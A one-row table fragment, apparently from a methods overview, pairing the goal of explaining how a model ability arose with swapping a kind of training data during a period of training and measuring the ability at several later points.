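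| Explaining how an ability arose | A kind of data during a period of training | Replace it during that period and measure the ability at several later points |
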